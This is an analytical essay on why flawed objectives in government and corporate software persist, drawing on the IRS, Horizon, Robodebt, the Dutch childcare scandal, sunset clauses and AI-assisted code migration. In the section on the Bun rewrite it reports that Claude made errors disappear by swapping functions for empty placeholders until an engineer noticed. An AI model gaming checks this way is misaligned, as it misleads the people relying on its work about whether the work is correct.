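The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps American taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that virtually all the IRS's other systems depend directly or indirectly on the file's output. If Wimsatt is right, the file will probably be among the last things to change.

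The IRS has tried twice to replace its old system for processing individual tax returns. Nextgov's *IG* (2007) reported that the first replacement was handling 11 million accounts, but delays had kept it from processing another 22 million returns. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, the agency abandoned that attempt in 2009 and began another the same year. A key milestone in the second attempt slipped from 2014 to 2023. By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, calls the program one of the most complex modernizations in the federal government.

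Tight coupling probably contributed to the delays, because the IRS can't stop processing returns while it changes systems. GovExec's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reported that postponing one switch until after the 2025 tax season was expected to cost up to that amount. There were other obstacles too. In fiscal year 2024 the replacement program spent $71 million less than planned, partly because of contract changes and unused labor. In March 2025 the IRS paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. By early 2026, 42 percent of its technology staff had left or moved to other work, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*.

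The $2 billion is only about 0.04 percent of the $4.9 trillion the IRS collects in a year, so the government could afford to spend much more on a replacement if it considered this urgent. The old system mostly works, so the yearly harm of keeping it may be small. It also has not stopped Congress from changing the tax rules, and the IRS credits its management with putting the latest changes into effect for the 2026 filing season. So an old system can survive for sixty years without preserving the objectives it once served.

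The IRS has had less trouble retiring a system that less of the agency depended on. On November 19, 2026, it closed FIRE, which businesses used to report payments such as freelancers' fees, and required them to use a newer system. Filers now have to convert their files and, if they send returns directly, apply for new credentials, according to Zenwork's *IRS Shuts Down FIRE Today* (2026), a press release from a company that sells filing services. Bramwell (2026), in *IRS*, had reported in August that users would have to switch before the 2027 filing season.

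The IRS shifted much of the cost of change to the filers. In the example's terms, it paid $K$ and they paid most of $cN$. An agency that can do this may replace a system even when the total cost is very high. The benefits agency could probably impose new file formats on its contractors, but it couldn't order the courts to reopen their judgments at their own expense.

### The year 2000 and CrowdStrike

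The year-2000 repair shows that people can fix a fault in systems almost everyone depends on. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would have confused 2000 with 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. Few serious failures followed, but some countries that spent much less also had few problems, so part of the work may have been unnecessary.

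The Year 2000 problem was easier to correct than the benefits agency's objective because nobody could postpone the deadline, organizations risked failures in their own systems, and everyone agreed on the right date. The agency's fault has no deadline, it mostly harms other people, and the towns would dispute that it is a fault.

Many programmers also kept the two-digit year format. They set programs to read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, so other systems could keep sending two digits. This saved money because most of the systems that relied on the format didn't have to change, but it only postponed the problem, and some programs failed in 2020.

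A failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows how hard it can be to know in advance how many people depend on a piece of software. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Most of the cost fell on the people who depended on the software.

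Few airline passengers could have known that their flights depended on CrowdStrike. Officials at the benefits agency might likewise know of only 175 of the 350 dependents, and so budget $225 million for a repair that would cost $400 million. Such surprises may explain some of the delays in replacing old government systems, though the IRS audits mostly list other reasons.

The CrowdStrike outage is weaker evidence that hidden dependence preserves faults, because the crashed computers were obvious and most were working again within about a week. The agency's recovery standard wouldn't crash anything, so a fault in it would be harder to notice.

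### AI and the cost of rewriting code

AI may make repairs much cheaper by lowering $c$. The best evidence so far is the conversion of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he converted 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, using up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at once. At the model's list price, the work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

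Sumner, who created Bun, writes that the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for such a project until very recently. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that the new version is in use.

The conversion relied on tests that most old systems probably lack. Bun's tests made more than a million checks and were written in a third language, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions. He also had two copies of Claude review each change. The conversion still introduced 19 known faults, which his team fixed. At one stage Claude made errors disappear by replacing the affected functions with empty placeholders, a small example of pursuing a proxy objective. Sumner noticed and changed its instructions.

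*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) reports weaker results on a commercial system for managing shopping malls. Claude Code converted 12 of the system's features from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The work took an hour and cost about $50, but the new code matched only 70 percent of the original's 331 business rules and database operations. It matched 92 percent for simple features and 47 percent for complex ones.

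Most of the failures were omissions. Of the 100 rules and operations that didn't match, 42 belonged to neighboring parts of the program that the agent had overlooked, and only six were in code that did the wrong thing. For example, the old program could email managers about a purchase request and hold the request until they approved it. The new one recorded the request but never contacted them, so the conversion removed a human check without anyone deciding to remove it. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked in a single pass without human corrections, so newer models or a more careful process might do much better.

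Less is known about translating COBOL, the 1959 language that banks and governments still use. *IRONPROOF* (2026) warns that language models give no formal guarantee that a translation behaves like the original. It adds a solver, a program that tries to prove the two versions equivalent or find a case where they differ. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) tests translation between COBOL and Java on adapted programming exercises, which are far simpler than a tax system.

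According to *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026), checking that a new system matches the one it replaces remains difficult, and organizations often have to run both until they trust the replacement. Test data usually covers only some of the situations that can arise. Some old systems also have unintended behaviors that have become part of the product, and a replacement may have to reproduce these faults.

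Equivalence tests have a serious limit when the objective itself is wrong, because they check only whether new software matches the old. If the benefits agency's new software matched the old in every case, it would pass and continue to demand repayment of debts people didn't owe, while a version that paid everyone correctly would fail.

### What AI cannot rewrite

If AI cut the whole cost of adapting each dependent by 90 percent, repair would be worthwhile with up to 3,500 dependents. At 25 percent annual growth, the scheme would take 19 years to reach that number instead of nine. But AI could also help banks, towns and contractors build on the scheme faster. If the number of dependents grew by 50 percent a year, it would pass 3,500 after ten to eleven years, and most of the extra time would be lost.

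A 90 percent cut in the whole cost is also optimistic, because dependents have more to change than code. Suppose software makes up 40 percent of the $1 million and the rest goes to renegotiating contracts, retraining staff and replacing income that people had counted on. Even if AI cut the software cost to zero, repair would cost more than it was worth once there were more than 583 dependents, after 11 years. AI could help draft a new contract, but the other side would still have to accept it.

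FIRE's closure is a small example of this difference. AI could probably convert a business's files in minutes, but Zenwork reports that the IRS tells direct filers to allow up to 45 days for an application that involves identity checks and signatures from responsible officials. In the benefits agency's case, towns would probably need even longer to change their budgets, as would caseworkers to change their habits.

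Contracts and habits do end, though more slowly than code changes. Suppose the agency has 500 dependents, too many for repair to be worthwhile. It accepts no new ones, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year as their contracts expire. In the fourth year the number falls below 350, and repair becomes worthwhile again. If the agency instead accepts new dependents as fast as old ones leave, the number stays at 500 and repair never becomes worthwhile.

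## Whether formal human authority is enough to correct a fault

Even when a repair is worth making, somebody has to order it. At the benefits agency that is the minister, who keeps the legal right to change the audit standard throughout. How useful that right is depends on what she knows and who can make her act.

### When a superior overrules

Aghion and Tirole turn this into a simple model. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent studies the possible projects and recommends one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the agent with probability $e$. If she knows, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he recommends. If only he knows, she approves his choice, because picking blindly could be much worse. If neither knows, nothing happens. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability

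$$(1-E)\,e$$

If the principal has a 20 percent chance of being informed and the agent has a 90 percent chance, the agent's choice prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the time. The principal decides in 20 percent of cases, although she could legally overrule the agent in all of them.

Her loss depends on how well his preferences match hers. If his favorite project is worth half as much to her, on average, as her own favorite, she gets 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 56 percent of the best possible result. If their preferences match perfectly, she gets 92 percent. The model applies only while their aims are not too far apart, since a principal who expected his recommendations to harm her would refuse them all. She can also refuse to sign until he proves that a project is not one of the harmful ones, so authority has some value even to a principal who knows nothing about the individual projects.

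The agent may prefer to keep her uninformed. In the model, he gains from helping her learn only if her favorite project would give him more than a fraction $e$ of what his own would, or more than 90 percent when $e$ is 0.9. A contractor who earns a share of recoveries would get much less than that if the minister understood the audit standard, so he has no reason to explain it to her.

A principal can also let the agent act first and overrule him afterward. She does so only when the gain outweighs the drawbacks of intervening, so a slightly wrong choice is more likely to stand than a very wrong one.

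In this model the principal knows roughly how far the agent's aims differ from hers, but she wouldn't know this if the agent were software whose objective nobody had stated. The law requires correct payments, so the minister would assume that they are the objective of the agency's software and would approve its results too confidently.

In other ways software is easier to supervise. In the model, close supervision has a drawback, because a human agent puts less effort into his proposals if his superior often overrules him. Overruling software has no such effect, and the minister could have the software process a thousand invented households overnight to see what it rewards. But she would have to think of ordering the test, and the people who run the software may have reasons not to suggest it.

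### The Post Office and its computers

In Britain, self-employed postmasters run most post offices under contract. From 1999 the Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system went into use, and that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless held postmasters liable for the supposed losses and maintained that the data was always accurate. Ordinary bugs caused the false figures, but the Post Office itself had the flawed objective of recovering whatever the computer showed as missing.

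Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and from 2000 to 2013 it prosecuted 736 postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office inquiry must examine rule on IT evidence*. A change in the law helped the Post Office. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. The Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on it, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office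 scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

The right to challenge computer evidence was of little use to a defendant who couldn't examine the system that produced it. In *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*, the barrister Marshall describes the trial of Seema Misra, a postmistress whose accounts didn't balance. The prosecution taunted her for being unable to name a particular fault in her terminal, but the Post Office held the information she needed. The jury convicted her of theft. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, she had a formal right, but $E$, her probability of being informed, was close to zero.

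The Post Office's directors and the government, which owned the Post Office, could each have stopped the prosecutions at any time, but outsiders had to push them to act. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 under pressure from members of Parliament, and in July 2013 Second Sight reported that Horizon had contained bugs. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The prosecutions ended that autumn, but the people already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

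About 555 postmasters sued, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main claims. The government set up the inquiry in 2020 and gave it the power to compel witnesses in June 2021, according to a timeline by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. Public outrage followed a television drama about the case, and in May 2024 Parliament overturned about 900 convictions at once, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. By September 2026 the government had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

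The Horizon convictions have been overturned, but postmasters still use a version of the software. In a survey of 1,000 postmasters for the inquiry, 57 percent reported unexplained shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. Some of these shortfalls may have causes other than bugs. In May 2026, the Post Office was still contesting three appeals from people convicted on evidence from older software, even though its chairman had told Parliament that he favored overturning such convictions by law.

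### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme comes closer to the benefits agency, because its purpose was to save money by recovering overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. From 2015 the welfare department often divided a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a sign of debt. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The software would assign her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight and flag her benefits as a possible overpayment. Officials had previously asked employers for the real figures, but under the scheme she would have to find old payslips herself.

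The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that such averaging would be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. Ministers launched the scheme without that change. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, began ruling that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government did not appeal. His rulings bound it only in the individual cases, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so the scheme carried on. Officials also misled the ombudsman who investigated it. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was invalid, in a case brought by a public legal aid service. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million.

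In the Netherlands, the flawed objective lay in how a law was interpreted. The tax authority paid parents an allowance toward childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could demand the whole allowance back. Parents who received €9,000 and could document only €800 of a required €1,000 might therefore owe €9,000, not an amount proportional to the missing €200. The authority also used a machine learning model to choose which claims to check, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

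In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman published a critical report that August. Parents had the right to appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until it reversed itself in October 2019. By then two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had been asking questions for years and journalists were covering the case. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice," 2020) that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021.

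| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault or objective** | Recover every loss the software showed, real or not | Save money by treating average income as actual income | Reclaim the whole allowance for a small gap in the records |
| **Who could have stopped it** | Post Office directors, ministers | Ministers, department heads | Ministers, parliament, the highest administrative court |
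| **Early warning** | 1999, from Fujitsu staff and postmasters | Late 2014, from government lawyers | 2017 at the latest, from an internal lawyer and the ombudsman |
| **Time from that warning to correction** | About 14 years until prosecutions ended, 20 until the court ruling | About 5 years | Over 2 years, though the law dated from 2005 |
| **What forced it** | Outside accountants, a group lawsuit, a television drama | A test case in court | Members of parliament, journalists, a reversal by the court |

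None of these cases involved a language model. People eventually stopped all three practices, which supports the view that institutions correct their faults, at least within a generation. But governments hold inquiries into faults that someone has noticed, so these cases can't show how many others went unnoticed.

The cases also show that knowledge inside an organization isn't enough. In each case, somebody with access to the people in charge gave an early and accurate warning, but the practice continued. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal overrules her subordinate as soon as she learns of a better project, but the officials who ignored these warnings had an interest in not acting, because admitting the fault would have meant refunds, lost savings and blame.

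### How well people check a computer's advice

Many governments hope to prevent such cases by having a person review what the computer recommends. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require, and that requiring human review can make a faulty system look safe enough to use. He proposed that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

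Recent experiments support his doubts. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, diagnose six written cases. Some saw language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the others saw advice without errors. All were free to ignore the advice, but those who saw the flawed version scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

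Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran larger experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, participants could consult an AI assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. They were right about 25 percentage points more often than people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and about 15 points less often when it was wrong. Rewards and feedback for correct answers did not remove the effect.

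On those figures, the assistant helps on average as long as it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Deference can therefore be sensible, much like the principal's approval of her agent's choice, and still let a consistent fault through. The experiments are only a rough guide to government work, since the puzzles took minutes and nobody's income depended on the answer. A caseworker who sees similar claims every day might learn where the software goes wrong, but she might also have a quota that leaves her little time to check.

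Even a reviewer who judged every decision correctly could miss a flawed objective. If a caseworker at the benefits agency checked every demand for repayment and canceled all the false ones, she still wouldn't be looking for people the agency had underpaid. Somebody has to review what the agency counts as success, and the people who review individual claims usually have no authority to do that.

### Losing the ability to check

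People may also become worse at checking as they rely on AI. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

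In *Position*, a different 2026 paper from the one of that name on AI's values, Jaeho Kim and colleagues call the wider danger "AI Lock-In". They argue that excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills until they can't function well without it, which leaves individuals and whole countries exposed if the service fails or a hostile state cuts it off. They say this has already begun, and support their argument with detailed scenarios. This loss of ability could help a flawed objective last, but it is different from the objective itself becoming entrenched.

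Little technical research addresses the problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) did a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Ten papers dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none with deskilling. The search may have missed papers that use other terms, but the gap is large. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for it, including that such harm is hard to identify early and that AI companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

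Deskilling weakens formal authority by lowering the principal's chance of knowing better than the agent. If that chance falls from 20 to 10 percent in the earlier example, the agent's choice prevails 81 percent of the time instead of 72. Deskilling can also remove the alternative to using the agent. A minister who learns that the software is faulty can't switch it off if nobody at the agency remembers how to assess a claim by hand.

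### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

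These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 covers what the overseer must be able to understand, so a human signature alone doesn't satisfy it. But the doctors' results suggest that knowing about a bias may not remove it. The act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging might have fallen outside it. Nor does the act list the drafting of benefit rules as a high-risk use. A language model could therefore draft the benefits agency's audit standard, and ordinary software could apply it, without anyone having to meet Article 14.

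### When authority worked

Authority succeeded in the three scandals once people outside the organization had information that it did not control. Second Sight's accountants and the judge in the postmasters' lawsuit could examine evidence about Horizon that Misra never saw. The Australian ombudsman, by contrast, depended on what officials told him, and his investigation did not stop Robodebt. Aghion and Tirole's formula shows why independence matters. If the minister has three separate sources, each with a 20 percent chance of revealing the fault, the chance that at least one does is

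$$1-0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

and the agent's choice prevails about 46 percent of the time instead of 72. If all three rely on the agency's own reports, they add almost nothing. An AI adviser could be one of the three, provided that it has more to go on than those reports.

Information also had to reach someone others were obliged to answer. The postmasters and Amato had standing, a legal right to bring their complaint to a court. Carney's rulings show that standing in a single case is not always enough, because the government could lose without publicity and carry on as before. The group lawsuit and the test case worked better because their results were public and applied to many people.

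The people in charge also had a usable alternative. The Post Office could stop prosecuting without replacing Horizon, Australian officials could go back to asking for payslips, and the Dutch authority could reclaim only what parents actually owed. All three could end the worst of the harm without rebuilding a system, so these cases offer little evidence about faults that people can remove only by replacing the software. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that handing decisions to AI need not disempower people who keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

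Three cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, and a comparison with faults that nobody corrected would be more informative. But the cases suggest that the benefits agency's fault would be hardest to end where it affects people who never claim what they are owed. The widow who never claimed her supplement has no decision to appeal, whereas people who received false demands could sue, as the postmasters did.

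## Designing laws and systems so that they can be undone

The benefits agency is unlikely to hear from the widow who never claimed her supplement, so it may discover its fault late. How hard the fault is to correct by then depends partly on choices the agency makes when it first writes its rules. It can design the scheme to be easy to undo, but that takes money and effort, and the rules may turn out to need no correction.

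### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why people so often correct technologies late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow." In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling find that the many writers who cite this dilemma seldom engage deeply with the rest of his argument.

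Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A mistake in such a decision comes to light quickly, does little damage in the meantime and costs little to fix. This favors keeping several options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones. He was wary of projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. But large projects can be cheaper to run once they work, so flexibility can raise running costs.

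Whether the price is worth paying depends on how likely a mistake is. Suppose a rigid version of the agency's software costs $100 million to build and $400 million to reverse, while a flexible version costs $120 million to build and $50 million to reverse. If $p$ is the chance that the agency will have to reverse it, the flexible version is cheaper on average when

$$p\,(400-50) > 120-100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.057$$

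A 6 percent chance of reversal is enough to justify the extra $20 million. But the flexibility is useful only if somebody finds the agency's mistakes. Collingridge wanted decisions to include people whom officials usually leave out, which would help find them. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify those people or give them real influence.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) explains that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts. That difference matters a great deal because laws are so hard to pass. An American federal law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each has an even chance of wanting a rule gone, independently of the others. All three must agree to repeal a permanent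 rule, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. All three must also agree to renew a temporary rule, so it ends 87.5 percent of the time.

Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate the army regularly, in front of the voters. Gersen finds this argument plausible but not obviously right, since legislators may pass temporary laws more readily and examine them less closely at renewal.

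Texas has used sunsets systematically since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 agencies and other bodies are due for review over the next twelve years. Most will cease to exist on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for another twelve years. The commission's staff ask whether the state still needs the agency and how the agency oversees any AI it uses. They also ask regulatory agencies whether their performance measures match their mission. That question would expose the benefits agency's audit standard if staff asked it of benefits agencies too.

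The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their work. That is about 7 outright abolitions per 100 reviews. A scheme with a 7 percent risk of abolition every twelve years would have about a 9 percent chance of surviving 33 reviews, or nearly 400 years.

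However, abolishing an agency may leave its objective in place. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery to another department. Reviews can also change an agency that survives, and since 2001 about 80 percent of the sunset commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. But the state had been conducting sunset reviews for four decades when one found that it still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935.

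These figures come from the commission itself, and the process has critics in Texas. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, complains that special interests use renewal bills to enlarge government because the bills have to pass. At the benefits agency, the contractors could use a renewal bill to get a bigger share of recoveries.

### The PATRIOT Act and its successors

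After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set some of the most controversial ones to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions of these powers, four of them for three months or less. One power, Section 215, let the government demand any "tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. Congress had extended it at least six times by 2013, when journalists revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect telephone records in bulk.

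Journalists' revelations about the bulk collection changed the next renewal. The powers lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress then restored them with new limits. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress had not renewed them a year later. The expiry dates had not exposed the bulk collection, but once it was public, they forced Congress to vote, about nine and a half years after the first expiry date.

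Even then, the powers did not stop completely, because the law let investigators keep using them in cases that began before the expiry date. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026 with Section 702, which lets American agencies intercept foreigners' communications abroad. Congress passed two short extensions in April after failing to agree on reforms (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). The section lapsed on June 12, but the surveillance continued because a court had authorized it until March 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*). Two senators accused the government of withholding that court's opinion, which they said documented serious abuses, while it sought a renewal. In November more than two dozen groups urged Congress not to attach the renewal to a defense bill that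 was certain to pass (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*).

Similarly, if the benefits agency's audit standard expired but the law did not cover debts already recorded, contractors could go on collecting false debts for years.

### When an expiry date is credible

Research on temporary laws is divided. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes a 2025 study he coauthored, which found that agency sunsets were associated with fairly consistent gains, though these varied by state. He concludes that sunsets work when legislators might really let the law or agency expire, and are otherwise symbolic. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

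*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* helps explain why some expiry dates are more credible than others. Renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired. If the benefits agency's rules expired and nobody could pay housing support the next morning, parliament would renew them however bad they were. But if the old rules returned automatically and caseworkers still knew how to apply them, parliament could let the newer rules expire without interrupting payments.

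The sunset date also has to come while repair is still worthwhile. In the earlier example of growing dependence, 50 outside systems relied on the agency's scheme at first, their number grew by 25 percent a year, and repair was worth $400 million. After five years, 153 systems would rely on the scheme and repair would cost $203 million. After twelve years, the usual sunset interval in Texas, 728 systems would rely on it and repair would cost $778 million. Repair would have stopped being worthwhile three years earlier. An early date might also slow the growth in dependence, because a bank has less reason to rely on an income certificate that may soon disappear.

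MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) extends the idea to the largest decisions about AI, proposing that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people reauthorize them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations on permanent terms began after five years. He thinks temporary commitments are most useful for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have. He warns that he has not examined his proposals deeply and expects many to prove misguided.

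He adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. That could suit a benefits agency, because faster automation would bring an earlier review. If the agency's rules expired after two million automated decisions, it would face a review in five years if it made 400,000 decisions a year, and in one year if it made two million.

### Parts that can be replaced

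Lawmakers can more easily refuse to renew a scheme when they can drop one part and keep the rest. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas showed how to design software so that one part can be changed without disturbing the others. He compared two designs for a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The first gave each step its own module, so a change in how the program stored text could affect every module. In the second, each module hid from the others one decision that was likely to change, so changing how the program stored text affected only one module.

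In *Design Rules* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark estimated what such a design is worth. Suppose the benefits agency pays for a new version of its whole system and will use it only if it proves better than the old one. If the change in value follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the right to choose is worth about $0.4\sigma$. If the agency instead splits the system into $n$ equal, independent modules and keeps only the new ones that are better, the right is worth

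$$V \approx 0.4\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

With a standard deviation of $10 million, that is $4 million for the undivided system and $20 million for 25 modules. The figure is higher for the modules because the agency can accept good ones without also accepting bad ones.

Baldwin and Clark subtract the cost of designing and testing the modules, which can outweigh the gain. Modules can also slow a program down. Parnas warned that his second design could be less efficient because its parts would constantly have to call one another. In 2023, Amazon's Prime Video team reported that combining the separate services of a video-monitoring tool into one program had cut its running costs by 90 percent.

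Parnas's reasoning implies that a drafter should isolate whatever is most likely to be wrong. At the benefits agency, the part most likely to be wrong is the rule for scoring offices. If that rule were separate from the definition of income, parliament could replace it without disturbing the courts or the banks. The towns would still object, because they depend on the money the rule brings in, however it is written. Hyrum's law, named after the engineer Hyrum Wright, describes a version of this problem in software. Once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it visibly does, including things its designers never promised.

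### The right to leave

People can sometimes leave a faulty arrangement instead of waiting for it to improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Exit can weaken voice. When trucks began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who cared most about good service left, so the railways lost their most demanding critics. The railways also had little reason to win those customers back, because the state covered the losses.

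Claimants can't leave the only agency that pays housing support, so they need a way to push it to change. The agency, however, may be able to replace its contractor. When Deloitte estimated that changes to Georgia's benefits system would take about 3,000 hours each, a rival able to take over the work could have tested that figure by making its own bid.

The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. Since September 12, 2025, providers have been allowed to require at most two months' notice. They then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. They may charge customers for the costs of the switch until January 12, 2027, after which switching must be free.

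The fees were probably the easiest obstacle to remove. Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in early 2024, well before the rules applied. But Britain's competition regulator reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched provider each year. To switch, a customer whose software relies on one provider's special features still has to rewrite it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-made services under older contracts, and a benefits agency's software could well be custom-made.

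Leaving a supplier also doesn't change the objective. A new contractor could take over the agency's software in 30 days and pursue recoveries just as efficiently.

### Manual procedures and records of AI drafting

An agency can switch off faulty software only if its staff can work without the software for a while. Staff have to practice the manual procedure, because one that is only written down may fail when they need it. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching navigation by the stars years earlier, but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

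Regular practice could also reveal a wrong objective. Suppose the benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and has caseworkers decide a random 2 percent by hand, using the law and each household's circumstances instead of the software. If the agency underpays 6 percent of claims in ways the audit standard ignores, the 2,000 manual decisions should reveal about 120 of these underpayments. At two hours per claim, the manual decisions would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of two or three people. The widow would have only a 1 in 50 chance of being sampled in any year, but the agency would learn that there are claimants in her position.

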